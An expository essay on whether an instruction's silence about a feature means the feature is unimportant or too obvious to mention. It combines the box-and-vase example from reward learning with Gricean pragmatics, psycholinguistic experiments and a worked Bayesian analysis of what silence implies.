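# Whether an Unmentioned Feature Is Unimportant or Too Obvious to Mention

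## What is unclear when an instruction does not mention a feature?

An instruction covers only a small part of the outcome the speaker wants. Someone who tells an assistant "bring me the box" mentions a box and a destination, but leaves out the box's colour, the vase on the shortest path to it, and how long the errand may take, among many other things. The assistant can't leave these details open, because any box it brings will have some colour and the vase will end up either intact or broken.

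Most listeners would interpret the speaker's silence about the colour and the vase differently. If the colour mattered, the speaker would probably have named it, so a box of any colour will do. The vase matters so obviously that hardly anyone would think to mention it. Both guesses are sensible, but they are opposite conclusions from the same fact, that the speaker did not mention something.

The terms in this section come from robotics. The instructor is the person who gives the instruction, and the learner is the person or machine that must act on it. A feature is a property of outcomes that a person may or may not care about, such as the colour of the box or whether the vase is intact. A weight is a number for how much a feature adds to or subtracts from the value of an outcome, and a weight of zero means that the feature makes no difference. A reward function is a rule that scores outcomes,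 usually by multiplying each feature by its weight and adding the results. Reward learning means inferring a person's reward function from what they say, choose or do. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) lists sources from which a robot might infer the weights, which include demonstrations, choices between options, corrections and ordinary language.

Adding up the contributions of separate features is a simplification. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) adopts it because sums keep the computation feasible and any effect that isn't additive can be built into the definition of a feature. Both reasons go back to work by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell in 2000. For example, if a red box matters only on Fridays, "red box on a Friday" can be a feature.

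Using invented numbers for the errand, suppose the box's arrival is worth 10 points to the instructor and each second of waiting subtracts 0.1. The short path takes 10 seconds and breaks the vase, while a detour takes 20 seconds and leaves it intact. To score these outcomes, the learner also needs weights for the colour and for a broken vase, which the instructor has not supplied.

### Two readings of the same words

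On the indifference reading, an unmentioned feature has zero weight. Wellman and Doyle (1991) express the same idea without numbers in *Preferential Semantics for Goals*, a paper on how planning programs should interpret goals. In their account, a feature is neutral when any two outcomes that differ only in that feature are equally good.

On the taken-for-granted reading, the feature has a large weight and the instructor presumes that the learner knows this. The presumption is needed to explain the silence, because an instructor who cared about the vase but doubted that the learner knew this would have had a reason to mention it. The presumption can be false, since it is a belief about what someone else knows.

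Here is how the options score if a broken vase has a weight of zero, and if it has a weight of −50.

| What the learner does | Score, vase weight 0 | Score, vase weight −50 |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the short path and breaks the vase | 9 | −41 |
| Takes the detour and spares the vase | 8 | 8 |
| Leaves the box where it is | 0 | 0 |

With a weight of zero, the learner should walk through the vase to save ten seconds. With a weight of −50, it should take the detour, and if there were no detour, it should not fetch the box at all. In this example, any weight below −1 makes the detour worthwhile, and any weight below −9 makes an undelivered box better than a broken vase. A learner that settles on the taken-for-granted reading must therefore still determine the size of the weight and its sign, which depends on whether people want vases whole.

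The colour of the box could be unimportant or too obvious to mention, and so could the vase. The instruction "bring me the box" fits all four combinations. For example, in a warehouse where everybody knows that the red boxes hold acid, and where the vase is due to be thrown away, an instructor might use these words while taking the colour for granted and not caring about the vase.

Demonstrations without words can be unclear in a similar way. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a person who shows a robot how to carry a cup of coffee across a cluttered table. The person keeps the cup upright every time but passes a laptop at varying distances. The robot cannot tell whether the distance to the laptop does not matter or the demonstrations failed to show that it does.

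In their model, each feature φ has a weight θ and a number β for how consistently the person attends to it in the demonstrations. The probability of a demonstration is proportional to exp(Σ βθφ), so it depends on β and θ only through their product. If β is close to zero, so is the product, and every possible weight fits the demonstrations about equally well. Studying the same demonstrations for longer will not help, so Merker and colleagues add new demonstrations from the person and a language model's estimate of which features bear on the task. The parallel with the vase is only partial, because the person with the coffee cup was busy with other things, whereas the instructor who says nothing about the vase may be quite sure that the learner already knows.

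An instructor may also never have thought of the feature, in which case leaving it out does not imply that it is unimportant or that it is too obvious to mention. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) notes that designers cannot feasibly anticipate every unwanted effect.

### Where the vase comes from

The example of the box and the vase comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), an early agenda for research on accidents in machine learning. A designer wants a robot to move a box from one side of a room to the other, and a vase of water is in the robot's path. If the robot receives reward only for moving the box, it will probably knock over the vase. Broken vases became a stock example of a side effect, a change to the world that is not part of the task.

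A designer who foresees the broken vase can add a penalty for it, but Amodei and colleagues point out that a room contains many kinds of "vase". The robot might also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and it may not be feasible to identify and penalise every disruption. More generally, they argue that an objective covering one aspect of a large environment "may implicitly express indifference over other aspects of the environment". A robot that maximises it might cause a major disruption for a tiny gain on the task, such as the single point that the short path gains in the table. They suggest that the designer should have formalised something closer to "perform task X subject to common-sense constraints on the environment".

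In this original version, the designer writes a reward function and the robot maximises it, with no spoken instruction. Later retellings turned the case into a request. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which presents small test environments for learning agents, starts from what we want "if we ask a robot to move a box", then immediately returns to the objective function. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019), a woman called Alice asks a household robot to go to a purple door and forgets to add that it should not break vases on the way.

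One of the test rooms that Shah and colleagues built contains both kinds of omission. The reward function given to the robot mentions only the door, so it omits vases, toy trains and carpets alike. The true reward function also penalises broken vases and broken trains but gives no weight to walking on carpets, so only the omission of carpets is accurate. The paper compares this to the frame problem, an old difficulty in AI in which whoever describes an action to a program must specify what stays the same as well as what changes.

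### A missing term and an unspoken wish

The move from a written reward function to a request is easy to overlook, and it changes what an omission amounts to. In a written reward function the omission has a definite value. The rule "10 for the box, minus 0.1 per second" gives every outcome the same score as the rule "10 for the box, minus 0.1 per second, plus 0 for a broken vase". Leaving out the term and writing it with a zero weight are the same thing by arithmetic. The designer may care a great deal about the vase, but a program that simply maximises the written rule has no place for that concern. (The harm that can follow is a large subject of its own.)

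The instruction "Bring me the box" doesn't specify a weight for any feature, including the box. To score anything, a learner must first build a reward function from the sentence and whatever else it knows. This requires choosing a weight for each feature the instructor didn't mention, and zero is only one of many options. People choose with the help of expectations about how cooperative speakers talk, which the philosopher Paul Grice set out as maxims of conversation.

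Requests to software can also omit a feature either because it is obvious or because it is unimportant. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026), in *Implicit Intelligence*, observe that speakers rely on unstated constraints that they expect listeners to infer. One of their examples is "Delete old documents to free up space". The user expects the assistant to spare active projects and files without backups, but does not say so. The user also does not specify the order of deletion, presumably because it does not matter to them. An assistant that interprets the request as "free as much space as possible" and starts with the largest old files may destroy irreplaceable work.

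That assistant has interpreted the request, though it might seem to have taken it literally and added nothing. A learner that writes down one term for each thing the instructor mentioned, and no others, has assumed that the instructor is indifferent to everything else.

### "All else being equal"

Could a learner avoid choosing between the readings? Preference logic, the branch of logic that studies what follows from statements that one thing is better than another, offers a more cautious way to take the instruction. The Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright developed it in *The Logic of Preference* in 1963. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preference Logic* (2025) explains, one of his five principles, amplification, holds constant whatever a statement of preference does not mention. To prefer p to q is to prefer p to q when some further thing r is present in both cases,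 and also when r is absent from both:

p > q if and only if (p and r) > (q and r), and (p and not r) > (q and not r).

In *Everything else being equal*, van Benthem, Roy and Girard (2007) give the example of someone who would rather keep a raincoat than an umbrella. The preference holds whether they keep their boots in both cases or lose them in both. It does not extend to a choice in which keeping the raincoat means losing the boots, because that loss could reverse the preference. Von Wright (1972), in *The logic of preference reconsidered*, described such preferences as comparisons between possible worlds that differ only in the two states being compared.

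Wellman and Doyle apply the idea to goals. They propose that something is a goal if, for every way of fixing the rest of the outcome, having it is at least as good as not having it. They reject the cruder view that any outcome which achieves a goal is better than any outcome which does not, using the example of a hungry monkey whose goal is to have bananas. In some outcomes the monkey has bananas but waits for ages or slips on a peel, and many of these are worse than outcomes without bananas.

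In the errand, ignoring waiting time, if "the box is here" is a goal in this sense, it ranks a delivered box above no box only when the vase is in the same state in both outcomes, whether intact or broken. It does not rank a delivered box with a broken vase against a delivered box with an intact one, so the learner cannot use it to choose between the short path and the detour. If the short path is the only path, the learner must choose between a delivered box with a broken vase and no box with an intact vase, and the goal does not rank those either. The rule compares only outcomes that are otherwise equal, so it does not apply when the task itself changes the unmentioned feature.

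The all-else-equal reading is easy to confuse with indifference, but the two differ. If the learner takes the instruction to mean that color doesn't matter, a red box and a blue box tie, and the learner may bring either. The all-else-equal reading leaves the two boxes unranked, so the learner can't tell from the instruction whether either will do.

Wellman and Doyle accept that achieving a goal can leave things worse overall, and that goals alone do not determine what to do in every situation. They also prove that, where every combination of features is possible, the comparisons that follow from a set of goals are exactly those that hold in every preference ordering compatible with the goals. This result applies to the vase because both columns of the table are compatible with wanting the box. The all-else-equal reading therefore keeps what the two columns have in common and drops the point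 on which they disagree, which the learner needs to settle.

Van Benthem and colleagues distinguish the strict sense of the phrase from a looser one, "all other things being normal". In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a man who prefers red wine to white does not prefer it when the red is poisoned and the white is not, because he was talking about normal wine. Similarly, an instructor who asks for a box could be talking about normal deliveries, in which nothing breaks, so the request would not cover a route that breaks the vase. This is probably closer to what most instructors mean. But to use this looser sense, the learner must already know that a broken vase makes a delivery abnormal and that an unexpected colour does not.

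## Why do the rules of conversation support both readings?

Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, treated conversation as a cooperative activity, like two people mending a car. If one needs four screws, they expect the other to hand over four, not two or six. Grice stated similar expectations about conversation as maxims. The maxim of quantity has two parts, "Make your contribution as informative as is required" and "Do not make your contribution more informative than is required". The maxim of relation is "Be relevant", and other maxims cover truthfulness and clear wording. A listener who assumes the speaker is cooperating can work out things the speaker means but has not said, which Grice called implicatures.

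In one of his examples, a teacher writes a reference for a pupil who has applied for a philosophy job. The teacher praises the pupil's English and his attendance at tutorials, and says nothing else. The teacher must know how good the pupil is at philosophy and that the reader wants to hear about it, so the reader concludes that the pupil is no good at philosophy. The teacher also doesn't mention that the pupil has never set fire to a library, but no reader would conclude that he has. An employer cares about arson at least as much as about philosophy, but the reader took the absence of arson for granted and needed the teacher's opinion on the pupil's philosophy.

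### Two arguments that differ in one premise

Grice stated his maxims for exchanges of information but wanted to extend them to directing what other people do, which would cover requests. The maxims yield different arguments about the colour and the vase when applied to "bring me the box".

| | Colour of the box | Vase |
|---|---|---|
| Premise 1 | The instructor says what the learner needs to hear, and no more. | The instructor says what the learner needs to hear, and no more. |
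| Premise 2 | If the colour mattered, saying so would tell the learner something new. | If the vase mattered, saying so would tell the learner nothing new. |
| Premise 3 | The instructor did not mention the colour. | The instructor did not mention the vase. |
| Conclusion | The colour does not matter. | The silence is no evidence that the vase does not matter. |

The two arguments differ only in premise 2, which concerns whether mentioning the feature would have been informative. The colour argument uses the "say enough" half of the maxim of quantity, and the vase argument uses the "don't say too much" half.

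The colour argument has a stronger conclusion than the vase argument. If its premises hold, it gives the learner a new belief, while the vase argument only stops the learner from treating silence as evidence that the vase is unimportant. The learner still needs a reason to spare the vase, such as knowing that people generally want their vases whole. It can't get that knowledge from the instructor's silence, however well it reasons about conversation.

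Premise 2 also depends on what the instructor thinks the learner knows. For an implicature to work, Grice requires that both people have the relevant background knowledge and that both know or assume this. A household robot on its first day may not know that vases matter, but its owner, who assumes that everybody knows, still won't mention the vase. If the robot considers whether a mention would have told it anything new, it will conclude that it would have, and wrongly apply the colour argument to the vase.

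Premise 1 can also fail. In another of Grice's examples, someone asks where a friend lives and is told "Somewhere in the South of France". The answer is less specific than the asker needs, so they conclude that the speaker does not know the town. Similarly, an instructor who does not know that the red boxes stain carpets will not mention the colour.

Grice had doubts about the half of the maxim that the vase argument uses. He thought that saying too much might waste time without breaching cooperation. He also suspected that the maxim of relation already rules out information the listener does not need, because such information is beside the point. The vase argument holds even without that half of the maxim, since a needless reminder is irrelevant as well as excessive.

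### When does an omission count?

Grice gave two sentences that leave a connection unspecified but lead listeners to opposite assumptions about how close it is. People who hear "X is meeting a woman this evening" will normally assume that she is not X's wife, mother or sister, because the speaker would have mentioned a close connection. People who hear "I broke a finger yesterday" will assume that the finger was the speaker's own, because people who break a finger usually break their own.

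The American linguist Laurence Horn built a theory on this opposition in *Toward a New Taxonomy for Pragmatic Inference* (1984). He reduced most of Grice's maxims to two principles. The Q principle (for quantity) tells speakers to say as much as they can, because listeners want everything spelled out. The R principle (for relation) tells speakers to say no more than they must, because they want to save effort. The inference about the woman relies on Q and the inference about the finger on R. Horn made each principle subject to the other, which describes the tension well but doesn't tell a learner which one explains the silence about the vase.

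Stephen Levinson, a British linguist, came closer to a procedure in his book *Presumptive Meanings* (2000). Bultinck's *Review of Levinson, Presumptive Meanings* (2001) explains the book's three heuristics using Levinson's example, "There's a blue pyramid on the red cube".

- "What isn't said, isn't." The listener concludes that there is no cone on the red cube.
- "What is simply described is stereotypically exemplified." The listener concludes that the pyramid touches the cube, because things that are "on" other things usually do.
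- "What's said in an abnormal way, isn't normal." If the speaker says instead that a "blue cuboid block is supported by the red cube", the listener concludes that the block is not a regular cube.

Levinson's first heuristic would be absurd without a limit. A sentence about a pyramid on a cube does not mention the table under the cube, and nobody concludes that the table is missing. The heuristic therefore relies on salient contrasts between words. A contrast set is the things a speaker could as easily have said instead. When people are talking about toy blocks, "cone" is in the contrast set of "pyramid" and "table" is not.

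The heuristics can also conflict, so Levinson ranked them. The listener starts with what follows logically from the sentence, then adds inferences from contrasts, then inferences from abnormal wording, and finally assumptions about the stereotypical case. At each stage the listener leaves out anything that conflicts with what they have already accepted or with the general context. So if an assumption about the stereotypical case conflicts with an inference from a contrast, the listener drops the assumption.

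Levinson's ranking concerns how listeners interpret sentences in general, but it suggests a rule for the learner. If the unmentioned feature contrasts with something the instructor did mention, the learner should take the omission as a sign that the instructor doesn't care about the feature. Otherwise, the learner should assume whatever is normal.

### Three instructions

In "bring me the box", nothing contrasts with the vase, so the learner assumes a normal delivery, in which nothing breaks. The colour is a harder case. Kravtchenko and Demberg (2022), in *Informationally redundant utterances elicit pragmatic inferences*, note that linguists mostly apply the "say enough" maxim when a more precise description would have taken about the same effort. "The red box" is longer than "the box", so on a strict view the colour has no contrast set either. The learner must then assume the normal colour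 for a box, but boxes have no normal colour, so any box will do.

A looser view leads to the same conclusion. Kravtchenko and Demberg review several experiments in which speakers often mentioned a colour that the listener did not need, such as "the red cup" when only one cup was in sight. If speakers mention colour this readily, an instructor who cared about the colour would probably have mentioned it. Like the "all other things being normal" reading of a request, Levinson's heuristics rely on knowledge of what is normal but do not supply it.

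If the instructor adds "mind the lamp and the mirror" and a vase stands next to them, the instructor has named two of the three breakable things in the room, which form a contrast set. By Levinson's ranking, this contrast outweighs the assumption that people want vases unbroken, so the learner may treat the vase as expendable.

Most people would reasonably hesitate to do that, because the instructor may have listed only the things that are easy to overlook, such as a lamp with a trailing cord and a mirror leaning against the wall, while the vase is in plain view. If the contrast set is "hazards you might not notice", the vase never belonged on the list and its absence means nothing. The instructor's words are the same in both cases, so the rule gives a definite answer only once the learner has decided what the list is meant to cover. To decide that, it must ask which dangers the instructor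 thought it needed to hear about. This is premise 2 again, so the contrast set hasn't solved the problem.

An instructor who says "don't break the vase" is stating the obvious. Levinson's heuristic about abnormal wording comes closest to covering this, although the wording is ordinary and only the decision to say it is odd. Grice gives a similar example, in which someone asks how a friend is getting on in his new job at a bank and hears that he likes his colleagues and "hasn't been to prison yet". The listener would have assumed as much, so they look for the speaker's reason for mentioning it, and may conclude that the friend is the sort of person who would give in to temptation.

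### What people infer when they hear the obvious

Kravtchenko and Demberg tested this kind of inference in three experiments with 700 people each, using 24 short stories about everyday activities. In one story, John often goes to the grocery store near his flat. He comes home with groceries and talks to his roommate Susan, who then tells another roommate, "John just came back from the grocery store. He paid the cashier!" Participants used a slider from "Never" (scored as 0) to "Always" (scored as 100) to estimate how often John usually pays. Other participants read the same story without Susan's remark, so nobody rated the same activity twice.

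The experiments differed only in how Susan delivered the news. These are the average ratings for the predictable activities:

| Susan's remark | Rating without the remark | Rating with the remark | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| "He paid the cashier!" | 85.8 | 72.4 | 13.4 |
| "Oh yeah, and he paid the cashier." | 84.7 | 73.8 | 10.9 |
| "He paid the cashier." | 85.6 | 80.3 | 5.3 |

People who heard that John had paid became less sure that he usually does. They seem to have imagined John as someone whose paying would be news. When the remark ended in a plain full stop, the drop was statistically reliable but significantly smaller than in the other two conditions, which did not differ reliably from each other. *Modeling atypicality inferences in pragmatic reasoning* presents a probability model of the inference and reports that stressing the words aloud also strengthens it.

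Two controls suggest that the obviousness of the remark causes the drop. When the story began by explaining that John is usually broke and often doesn't pay, the remark with the exclamation mark was informative, and it barely changed the ratings (48.0 without it, 45.7 with it). The unpredictable remark "He got some apples!" did not lower the estimate of how often John buys apples, so the exclamation mark alone isn't responsible. The drop also tended to be larger in stories where the activity was more predictable.

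These averages hide large differences between people. Ryzhova, Mayn and Demberg (2023), in *What inferences do people actually make upon encountering informationally redundant utterances?*, asked 193 participants to rate the version with the exclamation mark and explain their ratings in writing. The ratings fell from 85.7 to 72.6, almost exactly as before. Two annotators then sorted the explanations without seeing the ratings. In 528 of the 1,056 explanations that clearly showed what the participant had concluded, the participant drew the inference. One, who read that Mary, a journalist, went to a restaurant and "ate there!", suggested that Mary sometimes goes to restaurants only to interview people. In another 457 explanations, participants treated the activity as normal, and in the other 71 they considered the inference and rejected it.

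Most participants were consistent. Eighty of them drew the inference in at least four of their six stories, and their ratings fell from about 85 to 51. Another 51 did not draw it in at least four stories, and the remark made no difference to their ratings. The average drop of 13 points therefore combines a large drop among some listeners with no change among others. People who scored higher on reasoning tests were more likely to draw the inference, perhaps because imagining why anyone would mention the cashier takes some ingenuity. Ryzhova and colleagues caution that people explained their ratings only after giving them, and may not have reported what they were thinking at the time.

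Instructors have a reason to leave obvious constraints unsaid, because stating them can mislead. "Don't break the vase!" could lead a listener to think that this vase is unusually precious, that the instructor considers them clumsy, or that breakages are normally acceptable in this house. Naming the vase also makes the omission of the lamp and the mirror conspicuous. The instructor may then need a longer list to protect them, and that list will have gaps too.

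The size of this harm is uncertain, because participants in these studies overheard one character talking about another's habits and were not given orders themselves. If the results do carry over to instructions, a calm reminder should do less harm than an emphatic one, since sentences ending in a plain full stop produced a drop of only about five points. An instructor who seriously doubts that the learner knows about vases would do better to mention them, even at the risk of sounding odd.

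### Are there default inferences at all?

Levinson regarded the inferences in his theory as defaults, which listeners draw automatically unless the context prevents it. He also thought that a single word or phrase could trigger them before the listener had taken in the whole sentence. Relevance theorists, who follow Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson, reject this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defaults in Semantics and Pragmatics*, they count such meanings as ordinary inferences from context. If they are right, listeners work out each time what this speaker would have bothered to tell them, rather than applying a standing rule that unmentioned things are normal.

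Levinson replied that relevance theory allows for nothing between the literal meaning of a sentence and one-off guesses about a particular occasion, even though many inferences recur across occasions with little change. He also estimated that forming the sounds of speech is about four times slower than the other processes involved in speaking and understanding, so speakers save time by leaving predictable things for listeners to fill in. This works only if listeners fill in what the speaker meant. Levinson pointed to experiments from the 1960s in which people coordinated their choices using only assumptions about what the other person would do by default.

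Horn made a similar defence in 2004. He wrote that, whatever the theory, some implicatures arise only in a special context, while others "go through unless a special context is present". Relevance theorists can accept this and explain it differently. Most rooms with vases are alike in the ways that matter, so a listener who reasons from context every time will keep reaching the same conclusion, which will look like a default.

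Bultinck makes the opposite objection to defaults. "John has three children" practically always means exactly three, and he argues that if an inference occurs every time, it is simpler to call it part of the meaning. That may be right for numbers, but not for the vase. An instructor can say "bring me the box, and never mind the vase" without contradiction, which would be impossible if "bring me the box" already meant that nothing may break. Grice considered it a characteristic feature of implicatures that speakers can cancel them in this way.

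The experimental evidence does not clearly favour either side. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reads it as suggesting that some meanings may well be automatic, but that reasoning plays a larger part than theorists first assumed. It contrasts Kissine and De Brabanter (2023) with Bull-Morales and colleagues (2026) on this point.

In three experiments reported in *Factors that affect derivation of atypicality inferences in humans*, Ryzhova (2026) tested whether distraction affects the inferences people draw when someone states the obvious. Participants followed stories like the one about John while either tracking a moving target or remembering words. Both Levinson's theory and relevance theory, as Ryzhova interprets them, predict that distracted people should draw fewer of these inferences, because the inferences depend heavily on context and should take effort. The extra task made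 people worse at answering questions about the stories, but it had no reliable effect on the inferences. Researchers have often treated effortlessness as the mark of a default inference. If people draw such context-dependent inferences even when distracted, effortlessness can't be used to distinguish between the two theories.

Ryzhova also found that people's tendency to draw these inferences correlated only weakly with their tendency to draw inferences from scales of words, such as taking "some" to mean "not all". The inference from "some" is the standard example of reasoning from a contrast set. A listener who is quick to notice what a speaker left out may therefore be no quicker than others to wonder why a speaker mentioned something obvious.

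For the errand, both camps predict that a person will normally spare the vase. They differ over how the listener reasons in an unusual place, such as the warehouse where the vase is due to be thrown away. On Levinson's account, the listener may first assume that the vase should stay whole and then drop the assumption, whereas relevance theorists hold that the assumption never arises. The listener behaves the same way in both cases, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the existing evidence cannot yet settle whether such inferences arise and are then cancelled or never arise.

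## How much does silence tell the learner?

Whether a remark would have told the learner anything new is usually a matter of degree. An instructor who cares about the vase might mention it one time in twenty, or nine times in ten. By treating this as a probability, the learner can work out how much to change its beliefs when the instructor says nothing.

In an invented example, 1,000 instructors each ask for a box when a vase stands on the shortest path. Of these, 980 care about the vase, but only one in twenty of those says so, which means 49 mention it and 931 do not. The other 20 don't care about the vase and never mention it. A learner that hears nothing about the vase is therefore working for one of 951 silent instructors, 931 of whom care about it. The probability that the vase matters is 931/951, or about 0.98.

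The general version needs three numbers. The prior, p, is the learner's probability that the feature matters before it takes the silence into account. The mention rate, m, is the probability that the instructor would mention the feature if it mattered, and n is the probability that the instructor would mention it if it did not. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives the posterior, which is the learner's probability after the silence:

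posterior = p(1 − m) / [p(1 − m) + (1 − p)(1 − n)]

The numerator is the share of instructors who care about the feature and stay silent, and the denominator is the share who stay silent for any reason.

We can compare the vase with two other features: the colour of a mug that the instructor has asked for, and an old jug, possibly an heirloom, near the box. In all three cases n is zero.

| Feature | Prior (p) | Mention rate (m) | Posterior after silence |
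|---|---|---|---|
| Vase | 0.98 | 0.05 | 0.98 |
| Colour of the mug | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.04 |
| Old jug | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.29 |

People who care which mug they get usually name the colour, so the learner can conclude from silence that any mug will do. The owner of an heirloom may assume that anyone can see it is precious, or may have stopped noticing it years ago. Silence about the jug lowers the learner's estimate that it matters only from 30% to 29%. The jug has the same prior as the mug's colour and the same mention rate as the vase, so the learner needs both numbers to interpret silence.

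### What silence can change

The effect of silence is easier to see in odds, the probability that the feature matters divided by the probability that it does not. Silence multiplies these odds by (1 − m)/(1 − n), where m is the probability that an instructor mentions a feature if it matters and n is the probability that they mention it if it doesn't. If m is at least as large as n, the multiplier is never above one, so silence can't raise the probability that the feature matters.

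The learner can therefore still conclude that the instructor cares about the vase, because the prior is high and the mention rate is low. Silence would point to indifference only if the mention rate were high, and the higher the prior, the higher that rate would have to be. Instructors who care about vases would have to mention them about 98% of the time for silence to bring the probability down to even odds. Some sources do mention nearly everything, though few people's instructions are that complete. *Damned by Faint Praise* (Harris, Corner and Hahn, 2009) gives the example of a railway timetable, which is supposed to include every stop, so if Oxford is not listed, the train will not stop there. When the mention rate is one, silence settles the matter for anyone who was not already certain.

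The rule that silence never raises the probability has an exception. An instructor can also mention the jug by saying "Never mind the jug", but would do so only if it did not matter. Suppose half the instructors who don't care about the jug would say this, so that n is 0.5. Silence then raises the probability that the jug matters from the prior of 0.30 to 0.45, because many of the instructors who don't care have spoken up and are no longer in the silent group. Harris and colleagues allow for this by letting a source affirm something, deny it or say nothing about it. They expect silence to count against a claim only when a source would be silent more often if the claim were false than if it were true.

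Repeated silence is harder to interpret because the silences may share a cause. Suppose an owner sends the robot past the old jug on twenty errands and never mentions it. If each silence were independent evidence, the posterior would fall from 0.30 to 0.13. But an owner who assumes on Monday that the robot knows about the jug will probably still assume so on Tuesday. In the extreme case, all twenty silences have the same cause, and the learner can infer no more from them than from the first.

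### Where the mention rate comes from

The invented mention rates were high for the mug and low for the vase because people tend to leave out what they expect the listener to already know. The rational speech act model, which Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced in 2012, describes this tendency mathematically. It is a probabilistic version of Grice's idea that speakers and listeners reason about each other.

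The speaker in the model compares the things they could say, including nothing at all. *Limits to the Rational Production of Discourse Connectives* states the usual measure of an utterance's value:

utility = log(probability that the listener gets the intended meaning) − cost of the utterance

The listener's prior beliefs are part of the first term, so a remark has little value if the listener would probably have reached the same conclusion without it. The speaker usually, but not always, chooses the utterance with the higher utility. *When redundancy is useful* (2019) puts separate weights on informativeness and cost. If both utterances have zero cost and the weight on informativeness is zero, the speaker picks at random. As that weight grows, the speaker chooses the more informative utterance more consistently.

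Applied to the errand, the model gives a formula for the mention rate. Let q be the instructor's estimate of the learner's prior. If the vase matters and the instructor says nothing, the instructor expects the learner to be right with probability q. Saying "mind the vase" raises that to one, at a cost c. With α as the weight on informativeness,

m = e^(−c) / (e^(−c) + q^α)

*Modeling atypicality inferences in pragmatic reasoning* uses an α of 7 and a cost of 3 for a plain remark. Its model concerns remarks about shopping trips, but the same settings give these mention rates for the errand:

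| Instructor's estimate of the learner's prior (q) | Mention rate (m) |
|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.05 |
| 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 0.70 | 0.38 |
| 0.50 | 0.86 |
| 0.30 | 0.996 |

An instructor who thinks the learner is 98% sure about vases will rarely mention one, while an instructor who thinks the learner is only 30% sure almost always will. The shopping model predicts the same pattern. If John nearly always pays the cashier, the speaker will leave that out. If he buys apples on about half of his trips, the speaker will usually mention them, and if he did something he does on only 5% of trips, the speaker will almost never leave it out.

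The direction of this effect is plausible, but the exact rates deserve little trust. Kravtchenko and Demberg, who built the shopping model, did not estimate its cost parameters from data, and they note that nobody has yet tested its predictions about what speakers say. The basic model also does not account for the stakes. If the learner is equally sure about a priceless vase and a cheap one, it gives both the same mention rate, though a real owner would probably say something about the priceless one just in case.

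Besides saving effort, a speaker may keep quiet to spare the listener's feelings. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (2021) describes versions of the framework in which speakers care about the listener's feelings as well as about being informative, for example when a friend asks about a haircut. An instructor may skip a reminder about the vase because it would sound condescending. This lowers the mention rate even when the instructor is unsure what the learner knows.

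### When the instructor misjudges the learner

The mention rate depends on q, the instructor's belief about the learner, while the learner updates from p, its actual prior belief. These can be far apart, as with the household robot on its first day. Suppose the robot is only 30% sure that vases matter, while its owner assumes it is 98% sure and so has a mention rate of 0.05.

If the robot realises what its owner assumes, it will treat the silence as uninformative and remain about 29% sure. If it wrongly thinks its owner knows how little the robot knows, it will use a mention rate of 0.996 and lower the probability to 0.002, dismissing a reasonable doubt even though its algebra is correct.

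A learner may also make the opposite mistake, wrongly believing that its instructor thinks it already knows about the mug's colour. It will then remain 29% sure that the colour matters, when using the correct mention rate of 0.90 would have lowered that to 4%, and it may waste time looking for the right mug.

Leaving things out can work well when the speaker has a good estimate of what the listener knows. Das, Demberg and Feit (2026), in *Must AI Spell It Out?*, reversed the usual roles by making a machine the speaker and a person the listener. After a briefing that covered either most or only a few of the problems to come, 114 participants watched four simulated drones for problems such as a failing battery. One voice assistant named every problem in full until it ran out of time. The other used a rational speech act model of what the listener knew. It might say only "battery low" to someone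 who had reason to expect trouble with drone 3, and use the time saved to report another problem.

Participants understood the shortened alerts almost as reliably as the full ones, and they detected more problems when the assistant shortened the alerts. Earlier simulations had predicted that this gain would be largest for listeners who already knew the most. In the experiment, it was largest in the scenes where participants had been told the least, perhaps because the assistant could tell them about more new problems. The results are encouraging for the model, but the researchers controlled the briefings, which made a listener's knowledge much easier to estimate, whereas the owner of a new robot has no comparable record of what the robot knows.

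### When should the learner protect a feature?

The learner does not have to decide which reading is correct before it acts. It can compare what it stands to lose with what caution costs, and protect the feature when

posterior × loss if the feature matters and is not protected > cost of protecting it

In the earlier errand, breaking the vase loses 50 points if the vase matters, and the detour loses one point because it takes ten more seconds. The learner should take the detour whenever the posterior probability that the vase matters is above 1/50, or 0.02. At a posterior of 0.98, the expected loss from the short path is about 49 points. If the prior is 0.98, silence could push the posterior below 0.02 only if instructors who cared about vases mentioned them more than 99.95% of the time.

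Suppose the learner would lose 5 points for bringing a mug of the wrong colour and half a point for bringing one of each colour. The expected loss from bringing one mug is 0.04 × 5 = 0.2 points, so one is enough. If the wrong colour would lose 50 points, the expected loss is 2 points, and the learner should bring both mugs even though it is 96% sure that the colour does not matter.

Whether the learner should protect the jug depends on how many points it must give up to do so. If it has a 29% chance of breaking an heirloom, and breaking one loses 20 points, the expected loss is 5.8 points, so a one-point detour is worth taking. If there is no detour and the learner can protect the jug only by giving up an errand worth 9 points, then by the rule it should carry on and accept the risk. Most people would want to ask first, and asking is often an easier way to protect the jug.

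The rule also shows how much the robot's mistake on its first day matters. At a posterior of 0.29, the expected loss from breaking the vase is 14.5 points, so the robot takes the detour. At 0.002, the expected loss is 0.1 points, so the robot walks straight ahead and breaks the vase.

These comparisons take the size of the loss as known. A learner that is unsure how much a broken jug would matter can use its average estimate.

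### Do people reason this way?

Harris and colleagues tested the formula directly, using a reference letter much like Grice's. They showed 95 undergraduates a university application from a pupil called James, who wanted to study mathematics. Some then read a reference saying only that he was punctual and tried to look smart. When the reference came from the maths teacher who had taught him throughout his A-levels, participants became less willing to admit him. When it came from a tutor who saw him once a term, the reference had no reliable effect. The tutor might not have known whether James was good at maths, so the mention rate was lower and the same silence counted for less.

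When the teacher first praised James's mathematical ability, the remark about punctuality helped him. Punctuality itself evidently did him no harm, which fits the explanation that participants had reacted to what the teacher left out.

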